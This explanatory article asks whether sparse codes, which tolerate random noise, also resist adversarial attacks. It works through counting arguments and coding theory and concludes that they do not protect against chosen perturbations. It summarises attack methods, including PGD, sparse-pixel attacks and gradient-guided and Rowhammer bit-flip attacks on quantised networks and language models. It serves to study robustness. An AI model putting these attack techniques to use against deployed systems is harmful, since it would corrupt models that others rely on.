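# Does the noise tolerance of sparse codes protect neural networks from adversarial attacks?

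## Sparse codes, random noise and adversarial examples

A sparse code represents an object, a sound or a word by switching on a few units out of many. Brains appear to use codes of roughly this kind, and engineers have borrowed the idea because a sparse code can still be recognised after a lot of random damage. Several researchers have proposed sparsity as a remedy for a well-documented weakness of artificial neural networks, the layered systems behind most current image and language software. Someone who knows the details of a network can often change its answer by altering its input very slightly. Whether sparsity helps depends on whether codes that tolerate random damage also tolerate damage that someone has designed.

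### Codes, overlap and the match threshold

A sparse binary code is a vector of n bits of which only a small number, w, are on. Here are three codes with n = 20 and w = 4, spaced out for legibility:

```
x = 0100 0010 0000 1000 0100
y = 0100 0010 0000 1000 0001
z = 0001 0010 1000 0000 0010
```

The overlap of two codes is the number of bits that are on in both. Codes x and y share positions 2, 7 and 13, so their overlap is 3, while x and z share only position 7. The match threshold, θ, is the smallest overlap at which two codes count as the same pattern. With θ = 3, y counts as a damaged copy of x and z does not. Lowering the threshold lets more heavily damaged codes match, but it also produces more false matches between unrelated codes.

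Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, use these definitions for much longer codes, typically with 1,024 to 65,536 bits and 10 to 40 of them on. With w = 40 and θ = 20, noise can change half of a code's on bits and the result still matches the original. Such a lenient threshold is affordable because unrelated codes hardly meet. If chance alone places the on bits, two codes with n = 2,048 and w = 40 share on average 40 × 40 / 2,048 of a bit, or about 0.8, which is nowhere near 20. (A counting formula gives the exact probability of a false match.)

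A dense code has about half of its bits on. Two random dense codes of 2,048 bits share on average 512 of their 1,024 on bits, so a threshold at half the on bits would accept about half of all unrelated codes. Sparse codes allow fewer patterns than dense ones. Twenty bits can form 1,048,576 patterns in all, but only 4,845 with exactly four bits on. The difference hardly matters at realistic lengths, because 40 on bits among 2,048 already allow about 2.37 × 10^84 codes, as Ahmad and Hawkins point out.

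### Where the idea comes from

The name goes back to *Sparse distributed memory* (Kanerva, 1988), which set out a model of human long-term memory. The model stores long strings of bits, say 1,000 bits each, in locations that have 1,000-bit addresses. There are 2^1000 possible addresses but perhaps a million locations. "Sparse" originally referred to this difference, because engineers can build only a small subset of the possible locations, as *A Cerebellar-Model Associative Memory as a Generalized Random-Access Memory* (Kanerva, 1989) explained. The stored strings are dense. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) took zeros and ones to be equally likely in them and attributed their tolerance of error to their length. By a binomial count, two random 1,000-bit strings differ in about 500 places, give or take about 16, so a string with 200 flipped bits is still unmistakably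 closest to its original. Codes can therefore tolerate noise without being sparse, although sparsity does make a very lenient overlap threshold workable.

Kanerva's memory contains a sparse code in the sense used here. An address activates a small fraction of all locations, those whose own addresses differ from it in at most a set number of bits. The record of which locations are active is a long binary vector with few ones, and similar addresses activate overlapping sets. To write a string, the memory adds it to counters in all the active locations. To read one, it sums those counters and takes a majority vote for each bit. In a Kanerva demonstration with 256-bit patterns, the memory stored nine noisy copies of a picture of a circle, each with 20 percent of its bits changed at random, but not the original picture. A tenth noisy copy, used as a cue, retrieved a much cleaner circle, which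 was then used as a cue and retrieved a nearly perfect one.

Recordings from animals supported the idea. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) recorded neurons in awake rats and found that sounds typically drove fewer than 5 percent of them above 20 spikes per second at any instant. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed two monkeys 2,250 natural images while imaging about 1,000 neurons in each animal's primary visual cortex. On average, an image drove about 0.5 percent of the neurons above half of their peak response.

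The weaker responses also carried information, however. A decoder restricted to the strongest 0.5 percent of responses identified the image about half as often as one that used all of them, and it needed the top 30 to 40 percent to reach nearly full accuracy. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found that monkey visual neurons range continuously from very selective cells to cells that respond in a graded way to most images, with some images pushing the firing rate below its resting level. A code in which a few neurons are fully on and the rest are silent is therefore an idealisation of the cortex.

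The idealisation is largely the work of Numenta, a California company that builds theories of the neocortex and tries to turn them into software. Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, applied it to a short stretch of dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives its input. Such a stretch carries about 20 to 300 synapses (connections from other cells) and produces a local spike when 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses are active together. In the model, θ is the number of active synapses needed for a spike. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, then applied the idea to trainable neural networks. They kept only the k most active units in each layer, fixed a randomly chosen share of the connections in some layers at zero, and measured accuracy on images and speech with random noise added.

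### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

A classifier f takes an input x, such as a list of an image's pixel values, and returns a label. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that is close to x but that f misclassifies. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far x′ can be from x, and is commonly measured in three ways. The ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any coordinate, the ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ0 budget limits how many coordinates change.

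These measures can give very different sizes for the same change. In a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 measures 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0. Turning one black pixel white measures 1 in all three. A claim that a network is robust therefore means little without stating which measure was used and how large a change was allowed.

To find adversarial examples, attackers usually follow the network's own gradients. The loss L(x, y) is a number that is large when the network does badly on an input x whose true label is y. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise it. One step of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, is

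```
x_{i+1} = Proj_B( x_i + α · g )
```

Here x_i is the altered input after i steps, and B is the set of all inputs within the budget ε of the original x. The search starts from a random point x_0 in B. The attacker computes g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest for a step of unit size, from the gradient ∇L(x_i, y), the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input coordinate. The step size is α. Proj_B moves any point outside B to the nearest point in B.

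Under an ℓ∞ budget, g is +1 or −1 for each pixel, matching the sign of that pixel's derivative, and Proj_B clips each pixel's total change to at most ε. Each step moves every pixel with a non-zero derivative by α in the direction that raises the loss. After many steps, perhaps 1,000, the attacker checks whether the label has changed. The method assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's architecture and weights.

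The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. A weak attack can overstate robustness because it may miss inputs that would fool the network. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, and got past all of them, although nearly all of the original papers had reported adaptive attacks of their own.

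Tolerating random noise is much easier for a network than withstanding a worst-case perturbation. Noise is drawn without regard to the classifier or the input, and a noise test estimates how often such changes cause errors. A worst-case perturbation is the most damaging change within the budget. In Ahmad and Scheinkman's image test, 10 percent noise sets about 78 of the 784 pixels, picked at random, to a near-white value. There are about 10^109 ways to pick those pixels. Suppose that one in a billion of these choices fooled the network on any given image. A test on ten thousand noisy images would almost certainly miss all the ones that did, but there would be about 10^100 of them for each image, and a directed search needs to find only one.

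### Three kinds of sparsity, and sparse attacks

Arguments on this question often conflate different senses of "sparse". Activation sparsity means that few units in a layer are active on any one input. Weight sparsity means that few connections between units are non-zero. Ahmad and Scheinkman combined the two. The hidden layer of their sparsest speech network has 1,500 units, and 100 of them (6.7 percent) are active on each input during training. Only 10 percent of the layer's incoming weights are non-zero. In *Subutai Ahmad on Applying HTM Ideas to Deep Learning*, a Numenta podcast interview about this work, Ahmad says they treat the two together because a unit's output comes from multiplying weights by incoming activations, and a zero on either side removes the product.

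Sparse weights and sparse activations differ a good deal for an attacker, because the zero weights stay fixed while the set of active units depends on the input, which the attacker controls. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network* (2025) argues that sparsity in a feature-extracting matrix W shrinks the norms that govern worst-case changes. These norms are roughly the largest factor by which W can magnify a change to its input. Because the argument is about a sparse matrix, it does not automatically apply to a layer with dense weights and few active units.

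Feature sparsity means that each feature is present in few inputs, however many units are active. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". A network may spread a rare feature across every unit of a layer, and may represent more features than the layer has dimensions (superposition). Conversely, a layer with few active units can use the same ones for many inputs. Ahmad and Scheinkman saw that a few units in their own design could come to be active on a large share of inputs, so they added a correction that favours units that have not been active recently.

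The "sparse" in "sparse attack" describes the perturbation rather than any of these. The attacker changes only a few pixels, under an ℓ0 budget, and the target can be dense. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, give broken pixels on a screen and stickers on road signs as physical examples. Ordinary PGD works poorly under this budget because a blend of two permitted changes may alter too many pixels. Their method therefore splits the change into a magnitude for each pixel and a mask that marks which pixels may change, and updates both using gradients.

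### The argument from noise to attacks

In the Numenta interview, Ahmad says that adding noise makes the accuracy of deep networks drop. The host suggests adversarial attacks, and Ahmad agrees that they are "sort of the extreme example of that" before explaining that high-dimensional sparse representations are more stable against noise. A listener could infer that sparse representations also protect networks from adversarial attacks.

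1. A long sparse code still matches its original after heavy corruption, and hardly ever matches an unrelated code.
2. An adversarial attack is a corruption.
3. A network whose layers hold sparse codes should therefore still classify attacked inputs correctly.

Ahmad does not claim the third step as a result. The experiments described later in the interview concern random noise. So do those in the 2019 paper, although it cites adversarial examples as one of its motivations.

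The inference can fail, first, because the attacker chooses the corruption. Part of the code's tolerance depends only on how many bits survive, so it holds no matter which ones are lost. But the low probability of false matches assumes that the bits are placed at random. Ahmad and Scheinkman note that error rates rise when the vectors do not come from a uniform random distribution, which can happen even without an adversary. An attacker with access to gradients can choose changes that are far from uniformly random.

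The noise tolerance of sparse codes can also fail to protect a network because the attacker corrupts the input, before the code exists. The counting argument covers damage to the bits of a finished code. An attacker alters pixels, and the encoder, the part that turns an input into its internal code, determines how many bits change. In Kanerva's memory this step preserves similarity by construction, since each location has a fixed address and is activated based on how many bits of that address differ from the input. Training does not guarantee this. In a layer that keeps its k largest values (k-winners-take-all, which other researchers have proposed as a defence), two units at 0.501 and 0.499 on either side of the cutoff trade places if the lower one rises by 0.003, which turns one bit of the code off and another on. The number of swaps that a small, well-aimed change to the pixels can cause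 depends on the encoder, so it can't be determined by counting codes.

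## The counting argument for noise tolerance

Once an encoder has produced a code, we can calculate how much random noise the code can tolerate. Ahmad and Hawkins did this in their 2015 paper by counting how many of all possible codes would match a given one.

### Counting the codes that match

Let C(n, w) stand for the number of ways to choose w things out of n, so that C(n, w) codes have exactly w of their n bits on. Fix one of these codes, x. To build a code that shares exactly b on bits with x, choose which b of x's on bits to reuse, then place the other w − b on bits among the n − w positions where x is off. Multiplying the two counts gives the number of such codes:

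```
N(b) = C(w, b) × C(n − w, w − b)
```

For 20-bit codes with four bits on, like the three printed earlier, the formula sorts all 4,845 codes by their overlap with x:

| Overlap b | Calculation | Number of codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 × 1,820 | 1,820 |
| 1 | 4 × 560 | 2,240 |
| 2 | 6 × 120 | 720 |
| 3 | 4 × 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 1 × 1 | 1 |

A code matches x if its overlap is θ or more. Adding up those rows and dividing by the total gives the probability that a randomly drawn code matches x by accident:

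```
P(false match) = [ N(θ) + N(θ+1) + … + N(w) ] / C(n, w)
```

With θ = 3, 65 of the 4,845 codes match, or about one in 75. That is far too many for a useful memory, but the rate of false matches falls very quickly as the codes get larger. For n = 1,024, w = 4 and θ = 2, Ahmad and Hawkins get one false match in 14,587. Raising w to 20 and θ to 10 brings the rate below one in 10^13. In both cases, a code can lose half of its on bits and still match.

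This is because a false match requires θ coincidences at once. With w = 4, the chance that two particular on bits of x are also on in a random code is (4 × 3) / (1,024 × 1,023). There are six possible pairs, so the chance of a false match is roughly one in 14,500. With w = 20, ten particular bits have to coincide, which has a chance of about 5.5 × 10^−19. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, which raises the chance of a false match to only about 10^−13.

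A memory that holds many patterns gives chance more opportunities. If it stores M patterns, all with the same number of on bits, the probability that a random code matches any of them obeys

```
P(any false match) ≤ M × P(false match)
```

The right-hand side adds up the M probabilities. It counts a code twice if the code matches two stored patterns, so the true probability can't be higher than this sum. With n = 1,024, w = 21 and θ = 14, the chance of matching one given pattern is about 8.8 × 10^−22. A billion stored patterns therefore produce a false match less than once in 10^12 random inputs, and each pattern can lose a third of its on bits and still match. False matches are much more common with small codes. With n = 64, w = 3 and θ = 2, a memory of ten patterns gives a false match about once in 22 inputs.

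The bound assumes that no two stored patterns match each other. This is a safe assumption for a billion patterns drawn at random with the settings above, because the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.0004. It would need to be checked for the codes that a trained network assigns to two similar photographs.

The same counting argument applies to a detector that checks only some of a pattern's on bits. Ahmad and Hawkins take a code with n = 2,048 and w = 40, store only 20 of the on bits, and set θ = 10. The chance that a random code matches is still less than 1 in 10^12, even though the threshold is only a quarter of the pattern's 40 on bits.

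### A shrinking share of a growing space

Ahmad and Scheinkman picture all possible codes as a large disc, and the codes that match x as a small disc inside it. Lowering θ widens the small disc, so x tolerates more noise but is more easily confused with other codes. Raising n enlarges both discs, but the large one grows much faster. The noise tolerance, meaning the share of on bits that can go missing, depends only on the ratio of θ to w, so raising n doesn't change it.

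The false-match formula gives these values for codes with about 2 percent of their bits on and a threshold at half of the on bits:

| n | w | θ | Chance that a random code matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 10 | 5 | 1 in 4.7 million |
| 1,024 | 20 | 10 | 1 in 1.1 × 10^13 |
| 2,048 | 40 | 20 | 1 in 4 × 10^25 |

Each doubling of the length roughly doubles the number of zeros, so the decline is exponential. This happens because w and θ grow along with n. If w stays at 20 and θ at 10, the chance of a false match follows a power law instead. Doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 divides it by about 1,000 (roughly 2^10), and the next doubling does about the same. Ahmad and Scheinkman also describe the decline in their simulation as exponential, but there the stored code has 24 on bits and θ is 12 at every length. By the formula, the chance in that simulation falls roughly as n^−12 for test codes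 with a fixed number of on bits. This is still very steep, but increasing the length alone reduces false matches less than an exponential decline would.

Layers of a real network hold graded activations instead of bits, so Ahmad and Scheinkman also simulated matches between sparse vectors of ordinary numbers. A weight vector and an activation vector now match when their dot product reaches a threshold. Components that are zero in either vector still contribute nothing, and the counting of overlaps still applies, but one very large value can now reach the threshold by itself.

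Their weight vectors had 32 non-zero entries between −1/32 and 1/32, and the non-zero activations ranged from 0 to 2S/32, where S sets the scale. With S = 1, false matches became rarer as the vectors got longer, much as they do for binary codes. With n held at 1,000, false matches became more common as S increased, because fewer shared components were needed to reach the threshold. The threshold was 1/192, half the expected dot product of a weight vector with itself. At S = 1, a single shared component contributes at most 2/1,024, so a false match needs at least three of them. At S = 3, one can be enough. The tolerance of sparse codes therefore extends to graded activations only if the two vectors have a similar scale.

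The formula also assumes that codes spread evenly over the whole space. Ahmad and Scheinkman describe an extreme case in which a system mostly sees the same ten inputs and error rates settle at around 10 percent. In their 2016 paper on dendrites, Ahmad and Hawkins assume random, uncorrelated activity and acknowledge that correlation raises overlaps above chance. They believe that sparse codes can tolerate a good deal of correlation, and leave other distributions to future work.

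Correlation between codes makes false matches more likely, by an amount that depends on its form. Suppose a layer has 2,048 units, each code uses 40 of them, and θ = 20. If all the codes come from the same 200 units instead of the whole layer, the chance of a false match rises from one in 4 × 10^25 to about one in 900,000. If they come from the same 100 units, it is about 7 percent. The unused units count towards n but do not help separate the codes. Ahmad and Scheinkman's correction in favour of recently inactive units addresses this problem.

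### What "50 percent noise" means

Ahmad and Hawkins (2015) write that sparse codes allow reliable classification with as much as 50 percent noise, measured as a share of the on bits. In a code with n = 2,048, w = 40 and θ = 20, moving 20 of the on bits to new positions turns 20 bits off and 20 others on, which changes 40 of the 2,048 bits, or about 2 percent. In the example with n = 1,024 and w = 4, 50 percent noise moves two on bits and changes 0.4 percent of the code. Moving half of the on bits in a dense 2,048-bit code would change 1,024 bits, and the result would be no closer to the original than a random dense code is.

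The noise tolerance is large relative to the distance between unrelated codes, which is probably a better yardstick than the two percent figure. Two unrelated codes with 40 on bits each differ in only about 78 places, so 40 changes take a code about halfway to an unrelated one. Lowering the threshold to θ = 10 would let noise move 30 of the 40 on bits, with a false-match rate of about one in 700 million.

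None of these percentages translates into a share of an image's pixels, because the encoder stands in between.

### Missed patterns and false matches

A memory can fail to recognise a damaged copy of a stored item, or it can mistake an unrelated item for a stored one. Under the counting argument, the memory is protected against these two errors in very different ways.

If a stored code loses v of its on bits, w − v remain, and the code still matches as long as v is no greater than w − θ. This does not depend on probability, so it holds whether the bits are lost to a hardware fault or chosen by an adversary. Bits that turn on elsewhere cannot prevent a match, because they do not lower the overlap with the original.

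The protection against false matches holds on average over all codes. With n = 1,024, w = 20 and θ = 10, fewer than one code in 10^13 matches x, but there are about 5.5 × 10^41 codes, so about 5 × 10^28 of them match. Random noise will almost never produce one of these, but anybody who knows x can construct one by copying ten of its on bits and putting the other ten anywhere. The false-match formula also doesn't give the number of bits an adversary would have to flip to turn one stored pattern into another, which requires a separate calculation.

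For a detector that samples only part of a pattern, misses can depend on chance as well. In Ahmad and Hawkins's 2016 model, a stretch of dendrite has s synapses onto a pattern of a active cells, and v of those cells fall silent. If the silent cells are a random choice, the number of synapses that lose their input follows the same kind of count as before:

```
P(miss) = sum over b from s − θ + 1 to s of  C(s, b) × C(a − s, v − b) / C(a, v)
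```

Here b is the number of the detector's inputs that have gone silent. In their example, the pattern has 300 active cells, and the detector has 30 synapses and a threshold of 12. The detector cannot miss the pattern if 18 or fewer cells fall silent, since at least 12 of its inputs survive. If 60 cells fall silent at random, the detector loses about six inputs on average, and the probability that it loses the 19 or more needed for a miss is below one in 10^7. However, someone who knew where the synapses were could cause a miss by silencing only 19 of the cells connected to the detector.

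The exact guarantee holds only up to w − θ lost bits (or s − θ for a sampling detector). Tolerance beyond that point relies on the damage being random. A classifier also has to choose between patterns, and an adversarial attacker usually wants the input to match the wrong stored pattern. The guarantee against misses does not prevent such false matches.

### A fairer comparison with dense codes

Ahmad and Scheinkman conclude that robust matching needs both sparsity and high dimensionality. Part of their evidence comes from the simulation with 24 on bits, where the match rate for sparse test vectors falls sharply as n grows, while the rate for dense test vectors, which have half of their bits on, stays high at every length.

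This comparison is unfair to the dense vectors because the stored code is still sparse, with 24 on bits, and only the test vector is dense. Each of those 24 positions is on in the test vector with a probability of about one half, so the overlap reaches 12 about 58 percent of the time, however long the vectors are. Overlap also does not penalize extra on bits, so a vector with every bit on would match every stored code perfectly. The simulation therefore shows that dense activity sets off a detector built for sparse patterns, which is a real concern for a neuron, but it does not measure how well a dense code survives noise.

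For that, the stored code should be dense too, and the threshold should suit it. If two codes each have w on bits and share b of them, they differ in exactly 2(w − b) places, which is their Hamming distance. Overlap and distance therefore rank codes identically, and only the threshold matters. Half of the on bits is too low a threshold for dense codes. With n = 2,048 bits and 1,024 of them on, raising the threshold from 512 to 640 reduces the chance of a false match to below one in 10^29, and the code can still lose 384 of its on bits, or 37.5 percent, and match.

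*Hyperdimensional Computing* (Kanerva, 2009) extends the earlier point about long dense strings to codes of 10,000 bits. More than a third of a code's bits can change at random before there is any real risk of confusing it with an unrelated code, and even related codes can still be told apart. For example, if A and B differ in only 2,500 places and noise changes a third of A's bits, the noisy version is on average 3,333 bits from A and about 4,166 from B, a gap of 17 standard deviations.

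A more direct comparison is to expose both kinds of code to the same noise. Each bit of a 2,048-bit code flips independently with probability one third, and the noisy code is matched to the nearest stored code by Hamming distance. Two unrelated dense codes differ in about 1,024 places, and the noisy code is closer to the original than to a given unrelated code by 341 bits on average, or about 11 standard deviations. Two unrelated sparse codes with 40 on bits differ in about 78 places, and the average margin is 26 bits, or about 3 standard deviations. A given unrelated sparse code is closer than the original roughly once in a thousand trials, so finding the original among a million stored codes would be hopeless. Under this kind of noise, the dense code is far more robust.

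This kind of noise disrupts sparse codes because it switches on hundreds of bits that were off. This cannot happen in a layer that always keeps exactly k units active, since a unit can turn on only if another turns off. So sparse codes tolerate noise well when something limits the number of on bits, and the counting argument assumes such a limit by comparing only codes with w bits on.

Other theoretical work also finds that sparsity matters less than the amount of redundancy. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, consider sparse binary codes in which random noise pushes each bit up or down with total probability q. For a memory of m codes and an allowed failure probability δ, they prove that retrieval works if q is less than one half, minus a term for the overlap between stored codes, minus a margin of

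```
√( ln(2m/δ) / 2w )
```

The margin depends on the number of on bits, w, but not on the length of the code. With 1,000 codes and δ = 1 percent, the margin is 0.39 for w = 40 and 0.12 for w = 400. So a code with more on bits has a better guarantee, provided it is long enough to keep overlaps small.

Some memories add many codes into a single vector and test which ones are present. For these, *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) finds that setting a large share of the entries to zero does not change capacity as long as some non-zero entries remain. The zeros equally weaken the signal from the wanted code and the interference from the others.

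*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) describes a network that tolerates noise without limiting how many units are on. The network stores patterns over a small set of hidden neurons and receives its input through a much larger set of visible ones. With enough visible neurons per hidden neuron, practically every on-off pattern of the hidden layer becomes a stable memory, and in most of those patterns about half of the hidden neurons are on. Recall works as long as the variance of the noise on each visible neuron is well below the ratio of visible to hidden neurons. In the paper's simulations this ratio was 100, while the signal has a variance of at most about 1, so the noise could be considerably stronger than the signal. The calculation assumes that the noise is independent across visible neurons and therefore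 averages out, but an attacker would have no reason to make the perturbations independent.

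## Chosen bit flips against the code itself

Suppose an attacker can flip the bits of a code directly instead of altering the input. This attacker has more access than someone who can only alter an image, but the assumption lets us count exactly how many bit flips a code can tolerate.

### Forty-one flips

This calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose two stored codes, x and z, each have n = 2,048 bits, of which w = 40 are on, and they share no on bits. A classifier receives a damaged copy of x and picks the stored code that shares more on bits with it.

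Turning off one of the 40 bits that are on in x lowers the overlap with x by one, and turning on one of the 40 bits that are on in z raises the overlap with z by one. Flipping any of the other 1,968 bits changes neither overlap.

First, let random noise flip each bit independently with probability p. Suppose A of x's on bits survive and B of z's bits turn on. The classifier is wrong if B is at least A, counting a tie as an error. The number of positions among the 80 that did not flip is S = A + (40 − B), so an error occurs exactly when S is at most 40. Since S is a binomial variable with 80 trials and success rate 1 − p,

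```
P(error) = sum over k from 0 to 40 of  C(80, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(80 − k)
```

With p = 0.2, the noise flips about 410 bits, ten times the number of bits that are on in x. About 16 of these flips land on the 80 positions that matter. S is then 64 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and the chance of an error is about 2 in a billion. With p = 0.3, or about 614 flips, the chance rises to about 1.4 in 10,000.

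An attacker who knows both codes can leave the other 1,968 positions alone. The undamaged code's overlap with x is 40 bits larger than its overlap with z, and each flip among the 80 positions reduces this lead by one. Forty flips produce a tie, and the 41st gives z the larger overlap. Flipping any 41 of the 80 positions works, so the attacker has about 10^23 successful choices, but 41 flips in random places would succeed only about once in 10^63 tries.

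The attacker needs to know z as well as x. An attacker who knows only x could still turn off all 40 of its on bits, leaving a blank code that matches nothing.

The code's tolerance for random damage is closer to its tolerance for chosen damage in a layer that always keeps exactly 40 units on, where every change is a swap between two units. An attacker needs 21 swaps to make z win, because each well-chosen swap reduces the lead by two. If 30 of the on bits move to random new positions, the chance of an error is still below one in 10 billion. But such a layer allows at most 40 swaps, so the code can survive at most about twice as many random swaps as chosen ones.

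### Why a longer code does not help

Two codes with w on bits each differ in at most 2w places, which happens when they share no on bits. An attacker who starts from one code and flips half of the differing places produces a code equally close to both. So if the memory holds more than one such code, none of them is guaranteed to survive w chosen flips, however large the code length n is.

Raising n does increase the tolerance to random flips, because it adds positions where flips do no harm. The next table shows how many random flips produce an error rate of 2 in a billion and how many chosen flips guarantee an error. The sparse codes share no on bits, and the two dense codes differ in 1,024 places, the average for random codes of that length.

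| Code | Places that differ | Random flips | Chosen flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n = 2,048, 40 bits on | 80 | 410 | 41 |
| n = 65,536, 40 bits on | 80 | 13,100 | 41 |
| n = 2,048, half of the bits on | 1,024 | 840 | 513 |

The longer sparse code tolerates 32 times as many random flips as the shorter one, but no more chosen flips. The dense code tolerates about twice as many random flips as the sparse code of the same length, but more than twelve times as many chosen flips.

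Sparsity is a weakness here because it keeps codes close together. Two random codes of length n with w active bits differ in 2w(1 − w/n) places on average. For n = 2,048, that is about 78 places when w = 40, 361 when w = 200 and 1,024 when w = 1,024. More protection from chosen flips therefore requires more active bits. Lengthening the code while keeping w = 40 can only raise the average from 78 towards 80.

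With many stored codes, an attacker can aim for the nearest one. Among a million random codes, the closest to x will probably share seven or eight on bits with it, so 33 or 34 flips are enough to cause an error. Random noise with p = 0.2 would still cause an error against all million codes only a few times in a thousand.

Thomas and colleagues, whose guarantee for random noise depends on the number of on bits, also prove one for chosen changes. Their memory merges s codes into one vector and counts an item as present if its overlap with that vector is at least w/2. If μ is the largest overlap between any two codes, as a share of w, the memory answers correctly as long as the number of chosen changes is below

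```
w × (1/2 − s × μ)
```

With w = 40, this is fewer than 20 changes at best. That is about half the limit in the two-code example, because here the attacker only has to get past a fixed threshold. Turning off 21 of an item's bits hides it, and turning on 20 bits of an absent item makes it appear present. The code's length affects the limit only through μ, which cannot fall below zero. For a single dense code, the guarantee instead grows in proportion to the length and covers up to about a quarter of the bits, or 512 out of 2,048.

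### Random and worst-case errors in coding theory

Coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noisy channels, has dealt with both random and chosen errors since it began at Bell Labs in the late 1940s. Claude Shannon described errors by their probabilities and asked how rarely decoding could fail. Richard Hamming designed codes that correct every pattern of errors up to a fixed number.

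In this field, a "code" is the set of allowed patterns, called codewords. The minimum distance, d, is the smallest number of places in which any two codewords differ. A decoder that picks the nearest codeword corrects any set of fewer than d/2 errors, wherever they fall. The binary Golay code, for example, has 4,096 codewords of 24 bits and a minimum distance of 8, so it corrects any three errors. Four errors in the wrong places can put the corrupted pattern halfway between two codewords.

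The minimum distance matters less for random errors than for chosen bit flips. A few pairs of codewords that lie close together hardly change the average error rate, because noise rarely turns one member of such a pair into the other. An attacker, however, can choose the flips that lead to the closest codeword. The false-match formula is an average over all codes, so it can also miss the risk from these close pairs.

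Engineers sometimes rearrange data so that real damage looks random. A compact disc stores neighbouring pieces of data far apart, so a scratch causes scattered errors that the player can correct. This works because the location of a scratch does not depend on the arrangement. Someone who knew the arrangement could place the same number of errors where they would do the most harm.

Dense codes also have a gap between random and chosen errors, but it is only about a factor of two. In a large family of binary codewords, the closest pair cannot differ in much more than half of the places, so the family can't guarantee correcting errors in more than about a quarter of the bits. Sufficiently long codes with few enough codewords can correct random errors in any share of the bits below one half. In sparse codes with a fixed number of on bits, the gap grows without limit as n increases.

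A sparse code in which every codeword has exactly w on bits is called a constant-weight code. Its minimum distance is twice the difference between w and the largest overlap of any two codewords. This distance reaches its maximum of 2w only when no two codewords share an on bit. With w = 40, a code of length n = 2,048 has room for only 51 such codewords, while a length of 65,536 allows 1,638. A longer code can therefore hold more patterns at the same minimum distance, but it doesn't protect each pattern against more worst-case bit flips.

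A one-hot code, the extreme case where w = 1, has d = 2 at any length, so it cannot guarantee correction of even one error. Classifiers usually use one-hot labels, and some proposed defences replace these with codewords that are further apart.

### Flipping the stored weights of a network

Experiments on trained networks have also found large differences between random and chosen flips, although they flipped bits in the weights rather than in the code. Many networks are quantised, with each weight stored as an 8-bit integer. The leading bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes the weight by 128. In an example from *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one flip turns a weight of 85 into −43.

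In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) used gradients to find the most damaging flips. Their search computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every stored bit. In each layer, it flips the bit with the largest derivative, records the new loss and restores the bit. It then flips the bit that raised the loss most, leaves it flipped and starts again. The search needs a few hundred sample images but not their true labels, because it uses the undamaged network's outputs as targets.

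They tested four image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1 percent. These are the median numbers of flips, over five trials, that pushed accuracy below 0.2 percent:

| Network | Stored weight bits | Accuracy before | Chosen flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
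| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

One hundred random bit flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The larger ResNets were no harder to break than the smaller one, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the median number of chosen flips needed to break a network rose from 10 with 20 layers to 18 with 56. Rakin and colleagues also tried flipping bits in a network during training, but this did not make it more robust.

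Later work made the attack more practical. Attackers can flip bits in a computer's memory with Rowhammer, which repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until cells in neighbouring rows change. Only some cells are susceptible, so attackers may be unable to flip every bit they would ideally target. *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore ranks bits by their gradients, then searches for a chain of damaging flips that the memory hardware permits.

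Newer attacks need less knowledge of the network. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) introduces CoarseHammer, an attack that does not read the weights. It looks for flippable memory cells that line up with chosen parts of the network, favouring parts with few weights. The median successful run needed two to four flips. In the same comparison, the gradient-guided search of Rakin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of four networks to chance within 6 to 19 flips. On two others it stopped too early, because accuracy had fallen to chance on the images used for the search but was still 13.0 and 50.3 percent on the evaluation images.

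*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) tests attacks that flip only one to three chosen bits in a large language model. The attacks succeeded about 96 to 98 percent of the time, within windows of 60 to 120 seconds.

All of these attacks corrupt weights, and the activations that make up a sparse code change only as a result. A flipped weight stays flipped and affects every input, which is why the search by Rakin and colleagues drives accuracy down only to chance. A conventional adversarial attack can push accuracy below chance because it tailors a change to each image.

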